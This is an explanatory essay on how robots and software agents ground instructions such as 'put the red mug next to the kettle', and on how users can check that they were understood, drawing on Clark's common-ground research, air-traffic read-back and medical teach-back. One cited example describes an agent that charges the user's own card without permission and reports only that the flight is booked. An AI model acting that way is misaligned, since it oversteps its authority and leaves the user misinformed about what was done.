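# Grounding Natural-Language Instructions in an Environment and Checking That the Agent Has Understood Them

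## Instructions, referents and what counts as understanding

Grounding a natural-language instruction means connecting its words to particular objects, places and actions in the environment where it will be carried out. Researchers use the word "agent" for a machine that takes such instructions, whether it is a robot with a camera and an arm or a program that works on files and web pages. An agent must make this connection for every request. Until it acts, an agent that has connected the words to the wrong things can look just like one that has understood, and most users cannot read its code or internal logic to check.

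A small household task illustrates most of the difficulties. A user tells a kitchen robot, "Put the red mug next to the kettle." The kitchen has one kettle, one blue mug and two red mugs, A by the sink and B on the shelf. The user means mug A, which they drank from this morning.

"The red mug" is a referring expression, a phrase that a speaker uses to pick out a particular thing. Its referent is the thing the user means, here mug A. A referent can also be a place, a file or a relation such as "next to". Reference resolution is the task of finding a phrase's referent in the environment. The word "mug" applies to every mug, so the robot needs more than software that recognises mugs to find the one the user means.

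What a robot needs to know to identify an object depends on the phrase used to describe it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that perceive, plan and correct themselves in a loop, begins with phrases that combine a category and a visible attribute, such as "the red cup". A vision model may detect the cups, bowls and colours in a scene and still choose the wrong object because it has not linked the colour to the cup. For "the cup next to the kettle", the robot must find both objects and then test the relation between them. "My cup" requires knowledge of who uses what, and "the cup I used earlier" requires a record of past events in which the robot has tracked the same cup across views. Even "the red mug" can depend on past events. If there are two red mugs in the room and the user means the one they drank from this morning, the current camera image does not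 show which one that is.

### Wrong referent, wrong requirement, wrong outcome

If the robot carries mug B to the kettle, it has the wrong referent. If it takes mug A but leaves it half a metre from the kettle, or pushes the sugar bowl aside to make room when the user wanted the bowl left alone, it has followed the wrong requirement. If it has the right mug and knows where to put it, but the mug slips and breaks, only the outcome is wrong. A fuller description of the mug would have prevented the first failure, and mentioning the distance or the sugar bowl would have prevented the second. Rewording the instruction would not have prevented the third, because the problem was the robot's grip.

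Requirements are the easiest of these to overlook because the user states so few of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, splits a task into a goal, constraints on how the agent may reach it, preferences among acceptable solutions, and a way of verifying the result. Its worked example is a robot that stores a sealed sample container in a cabinet. The goal is met if five conditions all hold at the end: the container is inside the cabinet, something supports it, the gripper has let go of it, it is upright, and the cabinet door is closed. Keeping the container upright throughout the move is a separate constraint. A mug of tea needs the same constraint, because a robot that checks only the mug's final position could record a success after spilling the tea.

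An agent can also read too much into an instruction. "Next to the kettle" does not specify a side. A robot that assumes the left has added a requirement, and may start clearing that side of the counter even though the right side is free. *From Language to Task Maps* (2026) describes a robot-arm system designed to avoid this. It turns each relation in an instruction into geometry and leaves open any choice the relation does not specify.

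In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, Quartey (2026) asks separately whether a robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal model of the world still matches reality. The first question covers both wrong referents and wrong requirements. The third overlaps with the other two. For example, if someone has swapped the two mugs since the robot last looked, the robot may read the sentence correctly, settle on mug A, drive to the sink where its map still places mug A, and pick up mug B.

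A specification is a precise statement of what must and must not happen, which a program can check. Quartey also points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction. This limits what a formal proof can do for the user. For example, a program might correctly prove that a plan ends with mug B beside the kettle and moves nothing else, even though the user meant a different mug.

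The reverse also happens, when an agent reads an instruction correctly but the result is bad. *Position* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A VLA can learn what objects are and what instructions mean by passive observation, but it can learn about friction, weight distribution and the feel of contact only from the results of acting. *APT* (2026), which presents a training method for VLAs, reports how often the robot follows the instruction separately from how often it completes the task. A single success rate would not distinguish a robot that reached for the wrong mug from one that reached for the right mug and fumbled it.

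### Three uses of the word "grounding"

The literature uses "grounding" for at least three things, and a claim that some system "grounds language" may concern any of them.

The oldest of the three in artificial intelligence is about meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. He compared the computer to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to perception through two kinds of representation. "Iconic" representations are analog copies of what reaches the senses, which let a system judge whether two inputs are alike. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything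 else, which lets the system name what it sees. More complex symbols are combinations of the basic ones. A robot with this kind of grounding can tell a mug from a bowl by looking, but that does not help it choose between two red mugs.

Choosing between them is grounding in the sense most common in robotics, which *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) defines as mapping linguistic expressions to objects and actions in the physical world. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language-technology researchers use the word more broadly, for any link between text and data or some other non-textual material, whereas cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate.

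In the third usage, the one from cognitive science, grounding produces common ground, which is what two parties both take to be understood between them and know that they both do. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out this idea for conversation in 1991. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply it to agents, meaning a practical alignment about the state of the world and what will happen next. They do not suggest that an agent understands in the way a person does. By this standard, an agent has understood the mug instruction if it has settled on the referents and requirements the user intended, and did so because of what the user said.

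How these senses fit together is partly in dispute. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count five senses in *The Vector Grounding Problem* and argue that Harnad's solution fails on its own terms, because it ties one representation to another inside the same system without explaining how either connects to the world. A user who wants a mug moved doesn't need to settle that argument, but the paper's discussion of mapping and common ground is more useful to her. Two speakers can attach the same expression to different things because they differ in what they perceive, know and take the words to mean, so they have to work out a shared way of connecting language to the world. In the kitchen, the robot's camera registers two red mugs, but the user thinks of mug B as the guests' mug and has not thought of it as "the red mug" for years. What she means by the phrase is clear to her,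 so she has no reason to suspect that it could mislead anyone.

### Uncertainty, vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

An instruction can leave an agent in doubt in several ways, and researchers in human-robot interaction have not distinguished them carefully. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite work that treats uncertainty and ambiguity as synonyms, and several studies that call a lack of information ambiguity. They propose using "uncertainty" only for incomplete knowledge, "vagueness" for concepts without definite boundaries, and "ambiguity" for expressions with two or more distinct interpretations. A fourth source of doubt is underspecification, where the instruction leaves out something the agent must know to act as the user wants.

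| | In the kitchen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A saucepan blocks the camera's view of the sink, so the robot cannot tell whether mug A is still there. | Looking from another angle |
| Vagueness | Five centimetres from the kettle is "next to" it and two metres is not, but thirty centimetres could go either way. | Choosing a distance that nobody would dispute |
| Ambiguity | "The red mug" could be mug A or mug B. | Asking the user, or knowing which mug she used this morning |
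| Underspecification | The sugar bowl fills the only free space by the kettle, and the user has not said whether the robot may move it. | Asking, or knowing the habits of the household |

The right-hand column shows why the distinction between the terms matters in practice. Looking harder at the two mugs will not reveal which one the user meant, so the robot should ask her. If it needs to know what is behind the saucepan and can see by rolling half a metre to the left, it should do that rather than waste her time with a question. Sun and colleagues make the same point with a toy car that may be under a table, where the sensible next action is to move and get a better view.

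The terms are less clearly separated in practice than in the table. Philosophers of language might object to calling the two-mug case ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes think "Jane's sister will come to visit" is ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, but that theorists in many domains find it useful to separate ambiguity from phenomena such as underspecification and vagueness. "The red mug" is a similar case, since the phrase has one dictionary meaning and two objects happen to fit it. A clearer example of ambiguity is "put the red mug next to the kettle on the tray", where the grammar allows two readings. Either the kettle is already on the tray, or the mug now beside the kettle should go onto the tray. The distinction matters less for an agent than for a linguist, because in both cases two readings fit the situation and lead to different actions,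 which is enough to make an instruction ambiguous for practical purposes.

Ambiguity and underspecification are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues class "deliver this glass to another room" as ambiguous because there are many rooms. But if the user just wants the glass out of the way, the phrase has a single reading and the robot can choose any other room. If she has the dining room in mind, the same words leave out something the robot needs. The robot cannot tell from the sentence alone which she means. Similarly, on a morning when both mugs are clean and she only wants something red for her tea, the robot can take either. *Physical AI* accordingly recommends clarification when the ambiguity would materially change the intended outcome or the acceptable risk.

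### What a correct result shows, and who can judge it

If the robot puts mug A next to the kettle and the user is satisfied, that is weak evidence that it understood her. A robot that chose at random between the two red mugs would be right half the time, and right five times in a row about once in 32 attempts. If the user wanted the mug by the sink on nine mornings out of ten, a robot that always fetched that mug would be right 90 per cent of the time without using anything she said. Its failure to understand would show only when she wanted a different mug.

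Robots that learn from demonstrations can acquire this sort of habit. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encoded but Not in Control* that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a given scene with the same task, so the scene alone is enough to predict what to do. They look for the problem by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) likewise treats task success as only an indirect sign of instruction following, because a robot can often solve the task without relying on the instruction. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since a robot that drops mug A on the way may have understood the instruction.

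The user is the final authority on what the instruction meant, because the referent of "the red mug" is whatever she meant by it, even if her description is inaccurate. Suppose mug A has faded to orange over the years and she still calls it the red mug. A robot that measures the colours and brings the redder mug B has applied the words correctly but fetched the wrong mug. Cameras and logs can establish where a mug is and provide clues to what she meant, such as which mug she used this morning, but her own account of what she meant takes precedence over those clues.

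The user decides what her instruction means, but she cannot always tell whether the agent has followed it. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, a position paper on how people and agents come to agree on a task, observe that people sometimes discover what they wanted only when they see a result. Users also see only part of what an agent did. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's own saved card and reports only that the flight is booked, leaving her unaware that she paid for it herself. Similarly, the user in the kitchen may find mug A where she wanted it and never learn that the robot moved her pills to make room. Bansal and colleagues conclude more generally that stating a goal is not enough for common ground, and that the user also needs a way to verify that the agent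 has understood it. A user who cannot read code or logic needs that evidence in a form such as a plain sentence, a picture or a visible movement.

Such a check can come before, during or after the agent acts. Beforehand, the agent can ask a clarification question to find out which reading the user means ("The one by the sink?"), give a read-back, which restates the instruction so that she can correct it, or show an approval prompt, which requests permission for one particular action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which software agents ask about an unresolved choice with real consequences before doing any work that depends on it. During the action, the user can watch the arm reach for the shelf and call out. *Plover* (2026) gives users of screen-operating agents a similar chance by keeping the plan visible and correctable as it runs, assuming that they know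 the intended path well enough to correct it. Afterwards, the user can inspect the result and some record of how the agent produced it. *HANSEL* (2026) aims to support this for web agents, so that users can check the finished work without staying involved throughout. Checking beforehand takes a moment of the user's attention on every request, including the many that the agent had understood correctly. Checking afterwards avoids this, but works only if the agent can still undo the mistake.

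## From the 1960s to 1991: a blocks-world program and experiments on how people agree on a reference

By the start of the 1970s, a program called SHRDLU could ask its user what she meant. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (Winograd, 1971) describes it as a simulated robot with a hand and an eye that moved toy blocks and pyramids on a display screen in response to typed English. It had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

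### Reference as a search

SHRDLU turned each noun phrase into a small program that searched a database of the scene. In one dialogue, the hand is holding a red block when the user types "find a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and asks for that block to be put into the box. The program must resolve the inner phrase, "the one you are holding", first. "The one" stands for "the block", so the program searches for every block in the hand. It finds a single object and replaces the phrase with that object's internal name. It then searches for any block taller than that object. Because the user typed "a block", any match will do, and the planning routines can favour one that is easy to pick up, such as a block with nothing on top. If the user had typed "the block which is taller", the program would have listed every match and expected exactly one.

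When the program found too many objects, it repeated the search using only facts that had come up in the current sentence or the one before. It then went back one sentence at a time until it had the right number of objects or too many. Near the start of the dialogue, the user types "grasp the pyramid" while there are three pyramids in the scene. The program replies that it does not understand which pyramid she means, and does nothing. Three inputs later, it can tell which object "the pyramid" refers to because it has just mentioned the blue pyramid in the box.

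SHRDLU handled pronouns differently. It scored each possible referent of "it" for plausibility, using values that Winograd called "fairly arbitrary". If one candidate scored clearly higher, the program printed its assumption ("By 'it', I assume you mean...") and carried on. Otherwise it asked the user to choose from a numbered list. It used the same kind of list for phrases with two meanings. For example, a user who asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes had to choose between "directly on the surface" and anywhere above. The program asked only while the remaining readings led to different answers.

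Someone who knew nothing about programming could answer these questions, since the options came from the user's own words and from short paraphrases in the program's dictionary. The reply about the pyramids was less helpful because it offered no options, and the recency rule could pick the wrong object without any message to the user. Suppose the user in the kitchen has just asked whether the mug on the shelf is clean. Under SHRDLU's rule, "the red mug" in her next sentence would mean mug B, and the robot would fetch it without asking which mug she meant.

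All of this depended on a complete and correct list of objects. Winograd's program started with the size, shape, colour and position of everything on the table, which he assumed the robot would get from some sort of eye. The program interpreted "every block" as every block in its database. Winograd described the blocks model more as a world to talk about than as a realistic simulation of a robot.

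A robot with a real camera has to make its own list of objects, and a mistake in the list affects whether the robot asks which one is meant. Suppose the camera software detects each of the two red mugs nine times out of ten, independently. It finds both mugs 81 per cent of the time, so the search returns two matches and the robot asks. In another 18 per cent of cases it finds only one, so the robot sets off without asking, and in half of those cases it goes to the wrong mug. Properties also become uncertain, because software has to estimate the colour of a faded mug under a kitchen lamp, whereas SHRDLU's database listed the colour of each block.

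Even a perfect camera would leave a second assumption in place, that the user's phrase is already complete and the listener only has to work out what it fits. Psychologists once took much the same view of human speakers. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, trace it to an account by David Olson, in which a speaker, alone and in one step, looks over the alternatives and picks a description just sufficient to single out the target, such as "the small circle" when there are other circles and other small figures. Experiments with pairs of people cast doubt on that account.

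### Pairs of people and figures without names

In the 1960s Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people refer repeatedly to the same unfamiliar figures. Speakers used shorter and shorter phrases, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, point out that people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their phrases less than people whose listener could talk back. Both groups had practice describing the figures, so practice cannot account for the difference.

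Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs then looked at what the listener contributes. They recruited eight pairs of Stanford students and separated the two students in each pair with an opaque screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, showing silhouettes made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange her cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the cards in a new order every time, and the session took about 25 minutes.

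On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial this became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising intonation, and by the fourth it was "the ice skater". Descriptions shortened in this way across the pairs.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
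| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Placements settled by one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Placements where the matcher added a detail and asked if it was right | 37% | 2% |
| Placements where the pair went back over a description already accepted | 35% | 5% |

Olson's account can explain only some of the shortening. As a pair works through the 12 cards, fewer figures remain to confuse with the target, so a shorter description is enough. The choice shrinks from 12 to one in every trial, so descriptions should shorten at the same rate each time. But the director's descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial, by one word on the second and by 0.4 on the sixth. By the sixth trial, the pairs had settled on names, and the number of remaining cards hardly mattered.

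The matcher often helped to choose the name. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". He did, and on the next trial he used her description instead of his own. Another pair did not agree on what one figure looked like, and they called it "your monk" and "my machine-gun". Searching even a complete list of shapes would not identify the referent of "your monk" unless the list also recorded who had called it that.

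The eight pairs all came from one university and described shapes with no ordinary names, which the experimenters had picked to range from easy to hard. In a pilot study with pictures of common animals, many directors said just "the zebra" at the first attempt. But the shortening is well established. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, list several replications and describe a pair who needed 54 words for a figure on the first trial, 11 on the third and four on the sixth. It also occurs when one person tells another what to build, which is closer to instructing a robot. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions in human collaborative assembly*, an "Architect" told a "Builder" how to reconstruct towers of blocks. One Architect began with "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and by the third repetition was writing "upside down u". Researchers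 have since given this kind of task to people paired with language models.

A household robot would meet both situations. "Mug" is an ordinary word, like "zebra", but if there are two red mugs in the room, the user and the robot may need to agree on their own name for each. Each name would also have to describe something lasting, because "the mug by the sink" stops being accurate once someone moves the mug. In the tangram experiment, 90 per cent of the later references relied only on lasting properties, such as a figure's shape, and very few relied on temporary ones, such as its place in the previous list.

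### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that two people complete a reference together. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, extended the idea to conversation in general, using recordings of everyday British talk. They divided each contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the two clear up any trouble, and the listener gives evidence of having understood the utterance. The speaker has not asked a question or made a request until both phases are complete.

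The two people are trying to meet what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. They meet it when both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and both believe that they share this belief. Understanding is never perfect, and people demand more of it when more depends on it. A man who tells a stranger at a party where he lives needs her to understand very little, but if she is coming to dinner, he needs her to have the right street. By the same reasoning, "put the red mug next to the kettle" requires less certainty than "throw the red mug away".

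Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and that speakers who assumed success unless someone complained would often accept things they had little reason to believe. Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of such evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The kitchen examples are added here.

| Evidence | What the listener does | In the kitchen |
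|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps attending, with no sign of trouble | The robot stays turned towards the user |
| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever should come next | The arm moves towards the sink |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | "Okay." |
| Demonstration | Shows what he took the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase | "I'll move your mug from the sink to the kettle." |
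| Display | Repeats the speaker's words exactly | "Put the red mug next to the kettle." |

This order suits a telephone number, where the danger is that the listener has misheard a digit. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan discuss, customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. The order suits the two mugs badly, because evidence is useful to the user only if it would have been different had the robot misunderstood. A robot about to fetch mug B could repeat her sentence perfectly, and its "okay" would sound the same whichever mug it had chosen. She could see which mug it had picked from the movement of its arm, yet that movement ranks as the second-weakest kind of evidence. Clark and Schaefer allow for such cases, since they treat the kind of evidence that a given utterance needs as a question for research.

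In the kitchen, the user might present her request by saying, "Put the red mug next to the kettle." The robot hears every word correctly but has two candidates for "the red mug". Clark and Schaefer distinguish this state from not noticing that someone spoke and from noticing but mishearing, and each calls for a different response. "Pardon?" would only make her repeat what the robot has already heard, so it asks, "The one by the sink?" This begins a side sequence, a short exchange that deals with the trouble before the main business continues. She says "Yes", and they have now accepted the description "the red mug by the sink". The robot completes the acceptance phase by reaching toward the sink while she watches and lets it carry on.

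The repair could also come later. If the robot says "okay" and reaches for the shelf, she can see the mistake and say, "No, the one by the sink." In a human example from Clark and Schaefer, B asks who "evaluates" a property, meaning who sets the asking price. A names the building society's surveyor, and B realises from this answer that A has misunderstood the question, which a nod would not have revealed.

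If every presentation needs evidence of acceptance, and that evidence is itself a presentation, the exchange could go on forever. Clark and Schaefer answer that each round needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one recording, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the first speaker says "yes", and the listener accepts the "yes" by saying thank you. In the kitchen, the robot's question needs a "yes" in reply, and the robot can accept that "yes" just by moving its arm.

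The user is not careless to say only "the red mug". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that two people in a conversation try to minimise their combined work, a principle they call least collaborative effort. A speaker may not have time to compose a perfect description, the description may be too complicated to take in at once, or she may not know what the listener needs to hear. To get her phrase right the first time, the user would have to look round the kitchen for other red mugs, but the robot has already seen both. Together they do less work if she uses the short phrase and the robot asks when it needs to.

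### What the medium costs and what a shared view replaces

How much effort a question takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compared seven media, from face-to-face talk to letters, by eight features. People talking face to face share a place and can see and hear each other. Each receives words as the other produces them, both can send signals at once, and their turns stay in order. Email has none of these six features but has two that face-to-face talk lacks: the reader can reread a message, and the writer can revise it before sending.

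The features change eleven kinds of effort, which Clark and Brennan call costs. The speaker has to compose and produce an utterance, and the listener has to take it in and understand it. They share the other seven costs, which come from starting an exchange, delays, poor timing, changes of speaker, pointing at or showing things, mistakes, and repairs. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort in speech, where the listener can easily time it well. Someone typing would find it hard to time and might interrupt the other person. Clark and Brennan predict that people will check understanding in the ways that take the least combined effort in the medium they have.

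Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe an experiment by Philip Cohen that fits this prediction. One person told another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or by typing messages that appeared on both their screens. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask the other person to identify a part before going on. People who type instructions to an agent may therefore check its understanding less often, so the agent cannot take a lack of checks as a sign that it has understood.

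Later experiments varied what the person giving instructions could see. Darren Gergle, Robert Kraut and Susan Fussell report several in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (2013). A "helper" who knew the solution to an on-screen puzzle told a "worker" how to arrange the pieces. Pairs finished 30 to 40 per cent faster when the helper could see the worker's layout. The view helped most when the pieces were hard to describe and the pair had no ready names for them. Even a small delay in the view removed much of the benefit.

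When the helper could not see the layout, workers talked more because they had to report what she would otherwise have seen, for instance that they had found the piece and put it down. With a shared view, the helper can tell from a worker's move whether the worker has understood, without waiting for an "okay" or a question. She can also see how far the task has got and when to give the next instruction. That is useful even if nobody has misunderstood anything, so the gain in speed does not measure better understanding alone.

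A robot's movements could serve the user in the kitchen in the same way, but only if she is watching and the movement comes early enough for her to stop the robot. If she is in the next room, or sees the video several seconds late, the robot needs to tell her in words what its movements would have shown her.

### When both people wrongly think they agree

One objection to the theory is that speakers overestimate what they share with their listeners. A user who finds "the red mug" clear will take a nod as confirmation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that speakers can feel understood when they are not, and they explain why listeners might let this happen. A speaker who says "the keys" without hesitation implies that the phrase is good enough. A listener who questions it risks offending the speaker or looking slow, and adds to the work for both of them. So listeners sometimes pretend to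 understand and hope that the meaning will become clear later. Designers who want a robot to seem capable and not to bother people have a similar reason to make it say "okay" too readily.

The reply is that speakers do not have to judge correctly in advance what they share, because repair corrects their mistakes. The tangram pairs often began with descriptions that failed, but still misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures. This is good evidence that repair can work, though the conditions favoured it. The students knew that accuracy was the point of the task, and after every trial the experimenters told them which cards did not match. Outside a laboratory, a misunderstanding may go unnoticed for longer. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. He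 can say "I see" in either case, and they would then continue the conversation with different beliefs about what Ann meant.

How well repair works therefore depends on how soon the user or the robot can notice a misunderstanding. If the robot sets mug B down in front of the user, she sees the mistake at once. But if she asks it to throw out the old red mug and it says "okay", she may not find out which one it took until she next looks for hers.

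## From the 1990s: read-back, confirmation and displays of what the agent understood

In the 1990s, companies began to offer spoken dialogue systems for tasks such as booking train seats by telephone. Callers could not see what the system had recognised, so designers had to decide how much of each request it should repeat before acting on it. Pilots had long repeated instructions back to air traffic controllers, who could not otherwise tell what the pilots had heard. Robots can also show without words what they have understood, for instance by pointing.

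### Confirmation by voice

In explicit confirmation, the system asks the user to confirm its interpretation: "You want the red mug, yes?" In implicit confirmation, it includes the interpretation in what it says next: "Where shall I put the red mug?" A user who has no objection answers the question, so the check adds no extra turn. A user who had asked for the red jug must object instead of answering.

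Nuance, a maker of speech software, warns in its guide *Requesting confirmation* that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction, and recommends confirming related items together. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system made no errors, and explicit confirmation when it did.

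A system can estimate the risk that a conversation will contain an error. Speech recognisers give each result a confidence score. According to Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, the company's software compares this score with a high and a low threshold, then accepts the result, rejects it or asks for confirmation.

Suppose a system mishears 10 requests in every 100. Its confidence is high for 80 requests, including 2 it misheard, and low for the other 20, including 8 it misheard. If it confirms only the low-confidence requests, it asks 20 questions and acts on at least 2 errors. If it confirms everything, it asks 100 questions and could avoid all 10 errors, but only if the user notices every one.

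These scores measure how well the system recognized the words. A kitchen robot that correctly recognizes "the red mug" still needs a separate estimate of which mug the user means.

The wording of a question can also confirm part of the request. Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug. Eighty per cent preferred the robot to reply "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" rather than "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The researchers wrote the first version to show that the robot understood the speaker's goal, though they acknowledge that it may also sound more polite. The study measured only preferences, so we can't conclude from it whether either wording helps people catch mistakes.

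### Read-back in air traffic control

Air traffic control offers better evidence on catching mistakes. A controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for errors. Like the kitchen user checking the robot's version of her instruction, the controller knows what was meant and has to judge whether the read-back matches.

*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Pilots gave a full read-back of 60 per cent of the 9,409 substantive messages and a partial one of 26 per cent. They answered another 5 per cent with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", which gave the controller nothing to check. Full read-backs later became more common, and Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix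 found them in more than 82 per cent of cases in 2004.

The pilots made 81 read-back errors, fewer than one for every 100 messages. But the controllers failed to correct 32 of them, or 40 per cent. They missed 16 of the 29 wrong headings and 3 of the 14 wrong altitudes. In one case, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to a speed of 210. The pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller did not notice.

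Cardosi and colleagues point out that controllers have to listen for errors while doing other work, and that people are "predisposed to hear what we expect to hear". The kitchen user, who has only one red mug in mind, is predisposed in the same way.

If she missed errors as often as those controllers did, confirmation would prevent fewer errors than estimated earlier. Confirming only the 20 doubtful requests would leave about five errors and confirming all 100 would leave about four, so the extra 80 questions would prevent about one error.

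The 40 per cent figure depends on how researchers count. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) cite a later study that put read-back errors at 6 per cent and the share that controllers left uncorrected at 92 per cent. They note that different methods may explain the gap. Many differences between an instruction and its read-back are harmless. At Kennedy airport in New York, a pilot left out the word "right" when reading back a taxi instruction and the controller did not correct it, perhaps because a right turn was the obvious way to the runway. Software that compares the two messages would need to distinguish harmless omissions from those that matter.

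Few of the missed errors have serious consequences. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation, for every 163,000 uncorrected read-back errors. Sometimes the pilot misspeaks but has understood the instruction, and controllers also watch what the aircraft does. A household robot that relied on read-back alone would lack that second check.

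Long instructions are harder to repeat correctly. In the 1996 recordings, the error rate was 0.7 per cent for messages with one piece of information and 3.6 per cent for those with five, although it did not rise steadily. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, studied 51 hours of radio traffic between airports and found more errors once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommend a limit of three topics per message.

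Even a correct read-back does not guarantee the right action. One pilot in the 1996 recordings repeated a new radio frequency correctly and then dialled the wrong one.

### Teach-back in medicine

Pilots can read back an instruction by repeating the controller's words, but teach-back requires patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) describe how a health worker asks for this explanation, clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. In their review, they judged the method effective in 19 of 20 studies, though they rated seven of the studies as weak.

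*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of teach-back at an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. One group of 239 patients had the usual interview before going home. A later group of 244 had the same interview, and a nurse also asked them to restate their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to return. Researchers then questioned both groups.

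| | Usual interview | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a gap in understanding just afterwards | 49% | 11.9% |
| Patients with a gap after two to four days | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| Average time | 3 min 11 s | 1 min 39 s more |

The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. They also asked about the four topics that the nurse had just rehearsed, so some of the immediate gain could come from practice. The smaller difference a few days later is probably a better measure of what the patients had learned.

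People also use teach-back less often than they think. According to *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, medical residents in one study believed they used it 60 per cent of the time, but they actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time. Training raised actual use to 53 per cent. A programmer can make a robot give a read-back every time, but the user may not listen to it.

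When a robot restates an instruction in its own words, the wording has to show which object it has chosen. "The mug by the sink" identifies mug A, whereas "the crimson mug" reveals no more about the choice than an exact repetition would. The description also has to come from the same record that guides the arm. Otherwise a language model could turn the user's sentence into a fluent paraphrase about the sink while the arm moves towards the shelf, much as the pilot said one frequency and dialled another.

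Patients can also demonstrate what they have learned, just as a robot can show which mug it means. In a study that Talevski and colleagues review, 42 people with lung disease showed how they would use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86 per cent did it correctly, and after a second round all of them did.

### Pointing, outlines and overlays

Pointing is the simplest demonstration, but it works poorly at a distance. If two mugs stand 20 centimetres apart and the robot points from two metres away, the directions to them differ by less than six degrees, so an error of three degrees leaves the finger aimed at the gap between them. The robot can avoid this by moving closer or touching the mug.

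An outline on a camera image avoids this problem. The robot sends the user's phone a picture of the kitchen with mug A outlined, and she can see at once if it has chosen the wrong one. The picture should include both mugs, because a close-up of a red mug looks right to someone who has forgotten that there are two. It should also be recent, in case someone has moved them.

To show where the mug will go, the robot needs to mark a place as well as an object. It could project a circle of light onto the counter beside the kettle. A mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room, could show a transparent copy of the mug in its final position and the path the arm will take. The user can then judge whether that spot matches what she meant by the vague phrase "next to". But she has to be wearing the headset, and she may not know what every coloured line means.

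### Legible motion

The arm's own movement can also act as a display, without extra equipment. Many robots plan only to reach the object without hitting anything. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two further qualities, predictability and legibility. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

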